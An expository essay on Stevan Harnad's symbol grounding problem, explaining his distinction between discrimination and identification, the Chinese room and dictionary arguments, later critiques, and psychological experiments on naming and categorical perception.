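# Discrimination and identification in symbol grounding: Harnad's distinction and its use in judging machine concepts

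## The symbol grounding problem and the terms of the distinction

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols in a formal system, such as a computer program, can mean something to the system itself. A calculator can correctly display "4" by following its rules, but only the person using it thinks of four things. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked what such a system lacks and sketched a way to supply it. His solution depends on distinguishing two abilities that people commonly call "recognising". He used "discrimination" for judging whether two things are the same or different, and "identification" for giving a thing its right name. Researchers who study trained neural networks have since adopted the distinction, because a network can give right answers while sorting its inputs by concepts that nobody meant to teach it.

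### Symbol systems

"Symbol" is a technical term in this debate. Harnad (2003), in an encyclopedia entry also titled *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, defines a symbol as any object that belongs to a symbol system, and adds that the notion is of little use in isolation. He gives the example of the numeral "2", whose shape does not resemble two of anything. The rules of formal arithmetic determine which marks may follow which by their shapes alone, so a machine can apply them without error even if it has never had contact with a pair of objects. Someone who knows what the numerals stand for can still read every line of the working as a true statement about numbers.

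Harnad's 1990 definition of a symbol system has eight parts, which he put together from the work of Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn, Jerry Fodor and the founders of the theory of computation. In short, a symbol system consists of physical tokens of arbitrary shape, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, and explicit rules for manipulating them. The rules are also strings of tokens, and they operate only on the tokens' shapes. They combine and recombine tokens, so the system contains both simple tokens and composite strings. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable, which means that an interpreter can assign meanings to its parts so that everything it produces makes sense together.

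Under these conditions, a thermostat is not a symbol system. One can describe it as obeying the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no statement of that rule. The demand for a systematic interpretation is also hard to meet. In *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, Harnad (1994) imagines swapping the meanings of "true" and "false", or of "if" and "not", throughout English. Most of what people have written would stop making sense unless every other word changed its meaning to compensate. In a system with only two states, one meaning "Life is like a bagel" and the other "Life is not like a bagel", the meanings can be swapped without harm, and Harnad calls such systems trivial. He suspects but does not prove that rich systems resist reinterpretation, and he concedes a few exceptions in formal logic, where "and" and "or" can trade places if negation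 is handled to match.

Even if he is right and some system has exactly one coherent interpretation, someone still has to interpret it. The constraint limits what an interpreter can take the symbols to mean, but it does not make them mean that to the machine.

This fact about calculators matters because Fodor and Pylyshyn had proposed, roughly, that the mind is a calculator of the same kind. On their view, thoughts are strings of symbols, thinking is manipulating those symbols by rule, and the physical material that does the manipulating is irrelevant, just as a program does the same thing on any computer that can run it. They need to explain where the symbols' meanings come from.

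### The room and the dictionary

Harnad introduces the problem with two examples involving Chinese. The older one comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His immediate target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer that he did not, although the story doesn't say, and programs of Schank's type could do the same.

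Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese shapes to pass out when certain other shapes come in, and he can follow them because they refer only to shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming batches a story and questions, and what he passes out answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands none of the Chinese, so running the program cannot be what produces understanding.

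Critics most often reply that Searle is only a part of the system and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book, leave the room and do all the work in his head, and still not understand any Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a further objection, that a running program might create an understander distinct from Searle, in which case his ignorance of Chinese proves very little. Harnad sides with Searle but needs only a fairly modest part of the argument. The symbols in the room have meaning in the way that words in a closed book do, because their interpretation is "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads.

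The second example is Harnad's own and has two versions. In the difficult one, a person has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters, in what Harnad calls a merry-go-round. The task is not quite hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages from little more, but they could also draw on a first language, knowledge of the world, word frequencies, and shrewd guesses about what the ancients were likely to write about.

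In the other version, the person must learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible. He also thinks this version is the fair comparison with a purely symbolic model of the mind, which has no earlier language to draw on. In his view, even the entire body of Chinese literature would get the learner no further than the dictionary did.

Textbook accounts sometimes merge Searle's Chinese room with Harnad's dictionary example. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the man in the room has a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Searle's man has a rule book in a language he understands, and the example asks whether giving flawless answers is enough for understanding. The dictionary learner doesn't answer questions. Her difficulty is that definitions lead only to other definitions, and one can accept that difficulty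 while rejecting Searle's conclusion about the room.

The dictionary version also has the merit of being measurable. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues asked how many words a learner must get from outside the dictionary before definitions can supply the rest. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to each word it helps to define. Where the arrows form a closed loop, a reader who knows none of the words in it cannot learn any of them by looking them up. A set of known words is therefore sufficient exactly when it includes at least one word from every loop.

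*Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) uses a toy dictionary to show how a few words can define the rest. "Apple", "banana" and "tomato" define no other word, so they can be removed. "Fruit", "red" and "yellow" then define no remaining word and can be removed too, followed by "color" and "edible". Six words remain, in the pairs good/bad, dark/light and no/not. A reader who knows one word from each pair can recover the whole dictionary, and there are eight ways to choose them. When Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues reduced four real dictionaries in this way, between 7% and 12% of the words remained, and they estimated that the smallest set sufficient to define all the others was about 1% of a dictionary. The calculation ignores grammar, keeps only the first meaning of each word and assumes that anyone who knows the defining words will understand the definition. Even so, it suggests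 that the number of words that must get their meaning from something other than definitions could be small.

### Why connecting the symbols to the world was not enough

Defenders of the symbolic theory, such as Fodor, replied that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world "in the right way". On this view, a computer's symbol "hamburger" will be about hamburgers if the computer has a camera and a pair of arms.

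Harnad agrees that a connection is needed but objects that the reply assumes the hard part, which is explaining how a system picks out, from the light that reaches its camera, all and only the things a symbol refers to. Explaining that would come close to explaining cognition itself. He remarks that if every defining word in the Chinese dictionary already had the right connection to the world, we would hardly need the words they define. *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition* (Harnad, 1992) gives more detail about the view he rejects, in which a self-contained symbol module does the real mental work and the sensors are peripherals that deliver data to it. In his own view, the processes that sort sensory input are part of the mind, and symbols detached from them lose their meanings.

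Searle had been harsher about cameras and motors. He supposed that some of the Chinese symbols entering the room came from a television camera and that some of those leaving it drove a robot's limbs. The man inside would not know this and would only have more symbols to shuffle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replied that a man sitting inside a robot's head is plainly the wrong kind of causal link, and that nothing follows about other kinds. Fodor also admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. Harnad's position is between the two. He argues that Searle can act out any program, because a program is the same whatever runs it, but cannot act out a light sensor without being one. A system whose sensing is an essential part of it therefore escapes the Chinese Room argument, and the theorist must describe the sensing.

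*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey of the field, argues that the symbol grounding problem is ill-posed because it assumes that minds are physical symbol systems. The objection has some merit, since a mind that isn't built from uninterpreted tokens doesn't need meanings attached to them afterwards. But Harnad was addressing people who did make the assumption, and his own proposal drops it, since it has no independent level of symbols. Even without that assumption, any system that uses names must somehow apply them to the right things.

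Harnad also limits the claim to models of the mind, and sees no reason to require intrinsic meaning in an automated dictionary that works. In the 2003 entry he allows that a robot could pick out everything its words refer to and still have no conscious experience, so grounding may be necessary for meaning but not sufficient.

### Discriminating and identifying

Harnad argues that a theory would have to explain what people can do with the objects, events and states of affairs around them. People can discriminate, manipulate, identify and describe them, and can also produce descriptions and respond to descriptions. In the 1990 paper he sets manipulation aside, assuming that what holds for the senses will also hold for movement. A machine that matched people in all of these abilities would pass what he calls the Total Turing Test. Alan Turing's original test involves only an exchange of written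 messages, so it does not show whether the machine could find a horse in a field.

For Harnad, to **discriminate** is to tell whether two inputs match and, when they do not, to judge how large the difference is. This is a relative judgement because it compares one input with another. To **identify** is to assign a unique and usually arbitrary response, a name, to a class of inputs, treating them all as equivalent in some respect. Harnad calls this an absolute judgement because it concerns whether a given input belongs to a particular category, without a second input for comparison.

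Harnad illustrates the distinction with horses. Discrimination is telling apart several horses, or several views of one horse, and judging how alike they are. Identification is reliably calling a single horse a horse, and not a mule, a donkey, a giraffe or a stone. The mule and the donkey matter more to the example than the stone because identification includes withholding the name from things that are easily mistaken for horses. Harnad adds in 1992 that which things are easily confused depends on the alternatives a learner has met. A child who has never seen a mule, for example, may appear to have mastered the word "horse".

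Harnad is most interested in identification among the abilities on the list because it belongs to both perception and language. A person can apply a name to an animal in a field and also use that name in a sentence. He proposes "iconic" internal representations for discriminating and "categorical" ones for identifying, as part of his argument that the ability to discriminate does not yield the ability to identify.

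Later writers do not always keep the terms apart. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), for instance, summarizes Harnad as placing judgements of how much inputs differ under identification, but he places them under discrimination. The difference matters for evidence about machines because many experiments measure degrees of similarity without any naming. Some recent work on neural networks also uses "identification" more strictly than Harnad, who requires only that the right name be applied to the right things. In the stricter sense, a symbol must stand for the exact concept its designer intended.

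### Neural networks and labelled examples

Harnad needed a mechanism that could learn which features separate horses from other things that look like them, and he suggested a neural network. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. The input, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, sets the activity of the first units. Each later unit multiplies the activity arriving through each connection by that connection's weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result. The activity of the last units is the network's output.

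Training sets the network's weights. The network receives an example for which the trainer has the correct label and produces an answer. Backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the answers usually match the labels, and they are often right for new examples too. This is supervised learning, which Harnad describes as learning where there is a right or wrong answer and mistakes have consequences that the learner can register. In his small example, a network must signal "short" for the four shortest of eight lines of different lengths and "long" for the rest.

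Such a network is not a symbol system by the 1990 criteria, because its patterns of connection do not break into parts that recombine according to a formal syntax. Harnad argues that the network therefore avoids the grounding problem but also lacks the structure that lets people build sentences out of names, so he gives it the limited job of linking names to things. Drew McDermott, in *Digital Computers as Red Herrings*, replied that neural networks and sensors are just two kinds of computational system, and that whatever gives their states meaning will work for most other kinds too. Harnad had partly conceded this in a footnote, where he allowed that a network may be only a special sort of symbolic program if an ordinary program that simulates it can do everything it does. The dispute is about how broadly to define computation, and it does not change the description of how the network learns.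 The trainer's labels correct the network's answers and affect its internal features only through those answers, so any features that give the right labels for the training examples satisfy the procedure equally well.

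## Harnad's argument that telling things apart does not yield naming

A person can see that two animals differ, and judge how much, without knowing what either animal is. Harnad concludes that discrimination is independent of identification and then asks what kind of internal representation each ability would need.

For discrimination he proposes the icon, or iconic representation, which is an internal analog copy of the pattern that an object projects onto the senses. "Analog" here means that the copy preserves the pattern's shape instead of describing it in symbols. A horse casts a different shape on the retina from every angle and distance, so even one horse produces a great many icons. The argument then has seven steps:

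1. To discriminate two inputs, a system only has to compare them with each other.
2. If it has an icon of each, it can lay one over the other and register the mismatch. No mismatch means "same", and the size of any mismatch measures how different the inputs are.
3. Icons are therefore enough for discrimination.
4. To identify an input, a system has to decide whether it belongs to a category, with no second input for comparison.
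5. Every view of every object produces its own icon, and the icons of a category's members blend continuously into the icons of things outside it.
6. Comparing icons therefore cannot show where the category ends.
7. Identification needs a filter that keeps the features which reliably separate members from the non-members that resemble them, and discards the rest.

Harnad calls the output of this filter a categorical representation.

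### Why icons suffice for comparing and fail for naming

The first three steps describe a very simple machine. It only superimposes the icons and registers the disparity, so nobody inside the head has to look at them. It needs little memory, because the two inputs are either present together or so close in time that a trace of the first persists. Solid objects are harder to compare, because two views of one horse do not match when superimposed. Harnad answers that a system could rotate a shape internally, or recover its three-dimensional form from flat projections. He thinks icons and such transformations would be all people needed if they could do nothing but discriminate.

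In *Re: The symbol grounding problem*, a message to an online discussion group, Harnad (1987) replied to a reader who saw little evidence that people have icons. He pointed out that people can compare and match things after one of them has disappeared, and that they seem to rotate shapes in their minds. A lingering copy would explain these abilities more simply than a stored verbal description would. He allowed that icons may be short-lived, and his model relies mainly on categorical representations over the long term.

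The argument depends mainly on step 5, which claims that icons are too numerous and that they blend into one another. The number of icons matters less, because a system with a large memory could store many icons with their names and give each new input the name of the closest match. The blending is harder to overcome. Suppose a simplified icon consists of two measurements on scales from 0 to 100, one for the paleness of the coat and one for the length of the ears. A white horse scores 90 and 30, a black horse 20 and 32, and a white donkey 88 and 60. If disparity is the sum of the differences, the white horse differs from the black horse by 72 and from the donkey by only 32, so a system that compares overall likeness will group the white horse with the donkey. If a filter discards coat colour, the white horse differs from the black horse by 2 and from the donkey by 30.

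With enough stored examples, matching might still succeed, because another white horse among them would be a closer match than the donkey. But the system would then rely on the names attached to its stored icons, which it did not get by comparing. Harnad's conclusion that the ability to compare does not yield the ability to name is therefore safer than his conclusion that naming requires a filter for selected features.

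Step 5 also depends on how categories are separated in the actual world. Harnad concedes that icons might be sufficient for naming if obvious gaps separated all the categories anyone had to sort, because a rough match would then be good enough. There is roughly such a gap between horses and stones, but not between horses and mules. Two years later he wrote that icons cannot support naming "except in trivial cases". He doesn't estimate how many real categories are trivial in this sense, and the more there are, the fewer need the filter. Perception may also create gaps where nature has none, an effect known as categorical perception.

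According to the 1987 message, what a learner's filter keeps depends on which things she has met that she could mistake for a horse, whereas an icon depends only on the input. Harnad answers the question "What's that?" with "Compared to What?" A learner who has sorted horses only from donkeys can tell them apart by their ears, but she will need another feature when she meets zebras. This is consistent with his later description of identification as an absolute judgement. The person naming a horse has no second animal in front of her, but she learned which features to rely on by telling horses from other things and finding out whether she was right.

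### From names to statements

The filter causally connects a name to things in the world, so the connection holds whether or not anyone interprets it. Harnad does not think this is enough for meaning. An icon does not mean a horse any more than a camera image does. A system that reliably produces "horse" in front of horses is only making a response. The response cannot be read as "This is a horse", because the system does not use "this", "a" or, most importantly, "is". Harnad calls a set of such names "an inert taxonomy".

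The names become symbols in the full sense when the system can combine them into statements about which things belong to which categories. Harnad's example is the string "zebra = horse & stripes", given to a robot that has learned from experience to name horses and stripes but has never encountered the word "zebra". When the robot first sees a zebra, its horse and stripe filters both respond to the animal's icon. This meets the definition, so the robot says "zebra" without any trial and error with zebras. The new name is connected to the world through the two old ones, and it can be used in further definitions.

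The same example shows how a dictionary can be useless to one reader and sufficient for another. Harnad illustrates his Chinese/Chinese dictionary with the entry for "zebra", which reads "striped horse". A learner who knows no Chinese gets two more unknown strings from it, but someone who can already name horses and stripes gets everything she needs to recognise a zebra.

The robot also needs "and", "not", "all" and a few other logical words, which do not name anything it could see. Harnad suggests that these would probably have to be innate, because a learner would already need them to notice that a category depends on two features together. He claims only that some names must be basic, not that "horse" is one of them, and admits that he doesn't know how many there are.

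He also anticipates the objection that a zebra is not a striped horse, but the objection is stronger than he makes it sound. By his own definition, naming horses includes withholding the name from animals that merely resemble them, as zebras do. A perfect horse filter would therefore reject zebras, and "horse & stripes" would pick out only horses with stripes painted on them. The robot in the example succeeds because its horse filter is loose enough to let zebras through. Harnad can accept this because he treats every filter as provisional. A category that works for the things a learner has met can be used to build others, and the learner revises it when a new case shows that it fails. But a compound name built from such categories takes on their errors as well as their grounding.

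### The network's job and the two tests

So far nothing explains how the filter comes to keep the right features. Some filters may be innate, but evolution could hardly have supplied one for every category that people would need. Harnad proposes that a neural network learns from icons paired with names until it relies on features that resolve the confusions it has met so far. Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, describes the network as "just a place-holder" for any mechanism that can learn such features, so another learning method might still work if neural networks proved too weak.

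The linguist George Lakoff had argued that a network trained on spatial relations already contained concepts, with no need for a level of symbols. Harnad answered that "there are no concepts at the level of neural net activity alone". In his view, a network that names things correctly detects features, but a concept also involves the icons that feed the network and the statements that use its names.

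Harnad proposes two tests of whether a whole system has grounded symbols. The formal test is whether it meets the eight criteria for a symbol system, and the behavioural test is whether it can discriminate, name and describe everything its symbols stand for. A calculator passes the first but fails the second. A network that only sorts animal pictures does part of what the second test requires, but it fails both because it cannot form descriptions. Harnad argues that if a system passes both, its interactions with the world fix what its symbols mean, so their meanings no longer depend on an outside interpreter.

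The formal test is hard to apply to Harnad's own proposal. One of its eight criteria is that the rules operate purely on the arbitrary shapes of the tokens. In a grounded system, however, what the filters respond to also restricts how the symbols may combine. In 1993 Harnad accepted that such a system might no longer fit the technical definition of a symbol system. A grounded system could therefore fail the test, read literally, even though it was meant to pass. A looser version would serve his purpose, requiring only that the names combine systematically into statements that make sense together.

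When the behavioural test covers the full range of human abilities, it becomes the Total Turing Test, which Harnad also calls T3. When a T3 robot produces "the cat is on the mat", it can also deal with the cat and the mat in ways that fit the sentence. It will go on picking out cats by that name even if nobody reads its output. A small demonstration proves much less, because many different mechanisms can reproduce one fragment of what people do. Harnad expects fewer mechanisms to fit as the range of abilities grows. He says he is "merely betting" on T3 and does not regard it as proof of meaning. He also allows that an ungrounded system might conceivably mean something.

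### Whether the members of a category share anything

Step 7 assumes that there are shared features for the filter to pick out, which many philosophers have doubted. Wittgenstein looked for a property common to all games and found only family resemblances. Similarly, if we list the features present in every view of one horse, then cross out those missing from some view of another horse, the list may end up empty. Fodor used this problem, called vanishing intersections, to support an extreme form of the theory that concepts are innate.

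Harnad replies that people do reliably sort horses from other things, and that something in the input must make this possible, or their success would be inexplicable. People are unlikely to discover what it is by introspection, because they have no insight into how they recognise things. The shared feature need not be simple. It may be the presence of one property or another, the absence of a property, a relation between parts, or something that emerges only after considerable processing. A model of human performance need not account for borderline cases on which people disagree, since it has to explain only the sorting that people can do.

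The reply rescues the argument but weakens it. If any rule that a mechanism can compute from the input counts as a feature, then things that are reliably given the same name share a feature by definition. Saying that all horses share a feature then adds little to saying that people can recognise horses.

Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, cite psychological evidence against the idea. They report that most studies of adults suggest human categories are graded and unstable, even for birds, which Harnad had offered as an all-or-none category. They also cite a finding that infants group objects by their use and function in particular settings, not by how they look. This evidence counts against a filter that works only upwards from the senses, with no influence from what the perceiver knows or is doing. It counts less against Harnad's minimal claim that the sorting people do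 consistently has some learnable basis. Christiansen and Chater also observe that few experimenters had given networks realistic sensory data, and that those attempts had usually failed. Networks now routinely name the contents of ordinary photographs, so learnable features evidently exist for many everyday categories, whether or not people use the same ones.

The computer scientist David Touretzky raised a narrower doubt. He accepted that "red" and "striped" could have a direct basis in sensation but thought that "horse" could not, because it is a conceptual category. Harnad asked what evidence could show that people sort horses in a radically different way from red things. He guessed that stripe detectors are largely inborn and that horse detectors take a good deal of learning, in which case they would differ in how they arise but not in what they do.

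### Whether comparing already requires a choice of features

Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024) question the first steps of Harnad's argument in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, a paper on connecting language models to robots. They suggest that an agent can judge how similar two inputs are only by identifying their salient features, which leaves unclear why some features count as salient and others do not. They look for the answer in the agent's physical interaction with the world. If they are right, discrimination also needs a filter for salient features, and Harnad cannot assign comparing and naming to separate mechanisms.

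Part of the objection's force comes from a change in the definition of discrimination. In the summary by Incao and colleagues, discriminating between two different inputs includes judging which elements distinguish them, whereas Harnad asks only how different they are. Laying one icon over another shows how much they differ without singling out any feature, much as one can see that two photocopies don't line up before finding where they differ.

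Yet a system must do some selecting before it can lay one icon over another. It must separate the horse from the field behind it and allow for distance, and Harnad mentions such problems only in a footnote. Even the invented example of the horses and the donkey involved a choice, because adding the two differences treats one point of coat colour as equal to one point of ear length. A different weighting would have produced different judgements of likeness.

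Comparison therefore relies on features more than the picture of superimposed icons suggests. Discrimination and identification can still be distinguished, because the choices that comparison requires need not depend on any category. A creature could use one set of weights to compare horses, chairs and clouds without having a name for anything. The horse filter, by contrast, has to come from sorting horses from other things, with some way of finding out which attempts were wrong.

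### Mistakes, mushrooms and unicorns

Christiansen and Chater's main objection concerns error. People sometimes mistake a pattern of shadows at night for a person, or miss a person standing in the bushes. These are mistakes only if the perceiver's concept is *person*. But if a symbol means whatever it correlates with in the world, then one triggered by both people and certain shadows means *person or pattern of shadows*, and applying it to the shadows is correct.

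The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a way out, in which the learning period fixes the content and later slips count as errors. Christiansen and Chater answer that no training set can do this. Even if a teacher gives perfect feedback on every example, the set is finite, and *person*, *person or pattern of shadows* and *person not in camouflage* may all fit it equally well. The learner's responses to new cases determine which of these it has acquired. But if it gets some of those cases wrong, then by the same standard it has not acquired *person*.

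They also reject the suggestion that only clear cases should count, because one has to know which concept is being applied before one can say which cases are clear. Daylight is a good condition for detecting people, so one might blame the night for the error. But for something that detects people or shadows, night is the good condition and daylight the bad one.

Harnad responds by imagining a world where mushrooms are the only food. Some are nourishing, and others that look almost the same cause sickness. A forager who eats the wrong kind falls ill, and one who passes up the right kind goes hungry while a friend eats. These consequences train the forager's internal networks until she can sort the mushrooms correctly. We can tell when she has made a mistake without a theory of what mushrooms "really" are. If she moves to new territory, the features she relied on to sort them may no longer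 work, and she would then have to find others.

This supplies a standard of error that doesn't depend on what the symbol happens to correlate with. It does not tell us which concept the forager has, and Harnad doesn't claim that it does. Two rules may agree about every mushroom in the first forest and disagree about some in the second, and until she eats one of those, the effects of what she eats cannot show which rule she is using. Her features are provisional, and he thinks the problem is to explain how people use the limited evidence they have to sort the things they can sort.

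The disagreement is therefore partly about the goal. Harnad says that grounding was not meant to guarantee a unique interpretation, since even a unique one would need an interpreter. He wants a connection between symbol and object that doesn't depend on an outside mind. Christiansen and Chater want to know what makes it a connection to *people*, rather than to people and some shadows. Their question could remain open even for a system that has the connection Harnad wants.

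Christiansen and Chater's other objection concerns names for things that don't exist, such as unicorns, which no network can learn to detect from experience. Harnad answers that the meanings of such names can be composed from those of grounded names. His extreme example is the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse whose horn vanishes without trace whenever anyone observes it with senses or instruments. The description is meaningful if its parts are grounded, even though nobody could ever confirm an instance. Christiansen and Chater reply that this makes too much depend on definitions. On this account, a word without a definition must refer to something real, so one could find out what exists by inspecting the language. To avoid that absurdity, every word would need a definition, which they say no one has ever maintained.

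The inference assumes without argument that the undefined word is meaningful. On Harnad's account, inspecting the language cannot establish this, because an undefined word that picks nothing out is ungrounded. Their psychological point is a bigger problem for him. They report a general consensus that ordinary words do not have definitions, but Harnad meant "zebra = horse & stripes" as a model for how most of the vocabulary gets its meaning.

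Harnad's general answer is that all this is an empirical matter, and that one should build systems and see whether they can do what people do. Christiansen and Chater had already heard this reply from him and were unimpressed. They wrote that anyone could say the same about ethics by claiming to be interested only in the science of what is good. They have a point about what it takes for a symbol to refer to one thing and not another, since a working robot would not settle that unless people already agreed on what reference requires. But whether a given mechanism can learn to name horses from the examples a child sees is an empirical question.

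### Where the feedback comes from

Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), reject Harnad's solution for a different reason. They hold that any real solution must satisfy a "zero semantical commitment condition". Under this condition, the system may have any sensors and learning procedures, but it may not start with built-in meanings, and nobody who already has meanings may supply them from outside.

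Taddeo and Floridi test the proposal on an imaginary robot called PERC, which has a camera and neural networks and is supposed to learn the category "quadruped animal". If its networks are supervised, a trainer chooses the examples and corrects the answers, so the category comes from the trainer. Unsupervised networks look for structure in the data without labels, but they argue that someone still has to build in biases towards the desired result and check whether the structure found makes sense. In either case, they conclude, PERC gets its meanings from people.

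Their summary departs from Harnad's proposal in one respect. They present discrimination as the stage that extracts the invariant features, and identification as the later step of attaching a name. In Harnad's account, discrimination works on unfiltered icons, and the filter that extracts the invariant features is for identification. This correction doesn't answer their complaint, which is about feedback, because the filter still learns from it.

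The mushroom example looks like a better answer because an upset stomach corrects the forager, so the feedback need not come from a teacher who knows what "toadstool" means. But Taddeo and Floridi do not accept this for artificial systems. Elsewhere in the same review, they examine a program that learns from rewards and punishments, and they object that the programmer decided what would count as success. The same objection would apply to a mushroom-eating robot, since somebody must have decided which mushrooms should make it "sick".

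Harnad and his critics Taddeo and Floridi require different kinds of independence. Harnad requires that the connection between a symbol and what it picks out, once it exists, work without an interpreter, as when a robot keeps picking out cats although nobody is reading its symbols. Taddeo and Floridi also require that the connection arise without help from anyone who already has meanings. This is very demanding, since children learn most of their words from people who already know them, and it would be odd to conclude that a child's word "horse" is not her own because a parent once corrected her about a donkey. Harnad's proposal is incomplete as an account of how meaning could arise where there was none before, but he set out to explain how a system's symbols could come to pick things out without an interpreter.

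Taddeo and Floridi also consider Harnad's claim that the problem is empirical. They argue that if this claim answers his critics, his strategy becomes too general to be of much interest, but if the strategy is a substantial theory of meaning, the critics' objections apply in full. The first half of this dilemma is too dismissive. The claim that naming requires more than comparing is quite specific, and experiments can bear on it even if it is not a theory of meaning.

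Taddeo and Floridi raise a harder question when they consider doing without the filter altogether. Berkeley held that there are no general ideas, and that the idea of one particular horse can stand for all horses. A robot might likewise use a single stored icon to represent the class. But if the icon is of a white horse, Taddeo and Floridi ask what would make it an icon of *horse* rather than of whiteness. Harnad would have to answer that the robot learns the difference by encountering black horses and white donkeys, and by being corrected or facing the consequences when it makes mistakes. A robot that has encountered only white horses, and no other white animals, could name them all correctly by colour alone.

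## Experiments on people who compare, name or fail to name

Harnad's statement that discrimination is independent of identification can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that people can compare things they cannot name. The stronger reading adds that learning the names does not change how people compare the things. Harnad's argument about icons needs only the weaker reading, and psychologists' experiments on both abilities support it much better than the stronger one.

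### How many tones people can name

In an absolute judgement experiment, a person is given one stimulus at a time and has to name it without comparing it to another. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956) reviewed several such experiments. In one, Irwin Pollack numbered a set of tones spaced at equal ratios between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second. Listeners heard a tone, answered with a number and were then told the right answer. They never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often made mistakes with five or more.

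Miller expressed the results in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. Each further bit doubles the number of alternatives, so choosing among N tones takes log₂N bits, or 3.8 bits for fourteen tones. The correlation between the tones and the answers shows how much of this information the listener passes on. The amount passed on rose with the number of tones at first, then levelled off at about 2.5 bits. Since 2^2.5 is about 6, the listener did only as well as someone who could sort the tones perfectly into six classes but had to guess within each class.

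Other simple properties gave similar limits, and stimuli that varied in several ways at once gave higher ones:

| What people had to name | Bits | Approximate number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer along a line | 3.2 to 3.9 | 10 to 15 |
| Pitch and loudness together | 3.1 | 9 |
| Six properties of a sound together | 7.2 | 150 |

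When fourteen tones cover Pollack's range, each is about 40% higher in frequency than the one below it, or roughly half an octave. Anyone with normal hearing can tell two such tones apart when one follows the other, so similarity between the tones does not explain why the listeners failed to name them. Changing the range by a factor of about 20 barely affected the limit. Listeners could name five high tones or five low tones without error, but not all ten in a single series.

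Miller was not writing about symbol grounding, but Harnad (2005) used Miller's results in *To Cognize is to Categorize* to illustrate the difference between discrimination and identification, which he calls categorization there. Harnad writes that along a single dimension such as size, the number of differences people can detect in pairs is "very large", but they can name only about seven regions.

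This is good evidence that people can compare what they cannot name, but it does not show that the two abilities use different internal representations. A listener might name a tone by comparing it with remembered examples of all fourteen, and she would make mistakes if her memory was less exact than her hearing. A single comparison mechanism with imprecise memory would produce both results. Pollack's numbers also stood for arbitrary points on one scale, so there was no distinguishing feature for a filter to detect. Miller could not explain why people with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 pitches.

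Sexing newborn chicks is closer to Harnad's problem of telling a horse from a donkey. Experts say that reaching the top level takes years of trial and error, with a master correcting mistakes. According to Harnad, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar identified the shape features that distinguish the sexes and taught them to novices, who soon reached a level that would normally take months of practice. Harnad doesn't report how well the novices could compare chicks beforehand, but such a short lesson could hardly have improved their eyesight. They needed to know which features to look at, as one would expect from his argument for a filter.

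### Speech sounds and the ABX task

Some experiments on speech seemed to show that comparing depends on naming. In 1957, Alvin Liberman and his colleagues at Haskins Laboratories reported on how people discriminate consonants. They synthesised a series of syllables that differed only in the brief glide in frequency at the start of one component of the sound, which they varied in even steps. Before the vowel "ah", a rising glide makes the syllable sound like "ba", a slightly falling one like "da" and a sharply falling one like "ga".

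In the identification task, listeners heard the syllables one at a time and named the consonant. *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* recounts that listeners switched rapidly from "b" to "d" at one point in the series and from "d" to "g" at a later one, although the sounds changed evenly.

The discrimination task used a procedure known as ABX:

1. The listener hears one syllable, A.
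2. She hears a different syllable, B.
3. She hears a third syllable, X, which is identical to either A or B.
4. She says whether X matches A or B. Guessing would give 50% correct answers.

Listeners did well when A and B lay on opposite sides of a boundary between consonants, and badly when they differed physically by the same amount but belonged to the same consonant. This is the classic pattern of categorical perception, and it appeared even though the task did not ask for names and seemed to require only comparison.

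Liberman and his colleagues assumed that two sounds with the same name can be told apart only by guessing. The assumption yields exact predictions. Take a stretch of the series where listeners use only the names "b" and "d". Let p be the probability that a listener calls A "b", and q the probability that she calls B "b". If she gives A and B the same name, she has to guess. If she gives them different names, she picks the one whose name matches the name she gives X. Averaging over all the possibilities, her probability of being right is

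½ + ½(p − q)²

If listeners call A "b" 95% of the time and B "b" 5% of the time, they should be right on about 90% of trials. If the figures are 95% and 85%, listeners should be right on 50.5% of trials, which is barely above chance.

*How musical experience affects tone perception efficiency* notes that listeners are often better at discriminating sounds within a category than their naming predicts. The prediction that people can tell apart only sounds they name differently is therefore too strict. If it were correct, even the modest reading of Harnad's claim would fail for these sounds. Naming predicts discrimination much better for consonants such as "b" and "d" than for vowels.

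McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, describes the effect as an artifact of the task's demands. He draws on fifty years of research with other methods, including measurements of eye movements and of electrical responses in the brain. The task could, for example, produce the effect through its demands on memory. A listener has to remember A and B until X arrives, and she forgets the exact sound sooner than the name "b". If she relies on the names, she will miss differences within a category even though she heard them.

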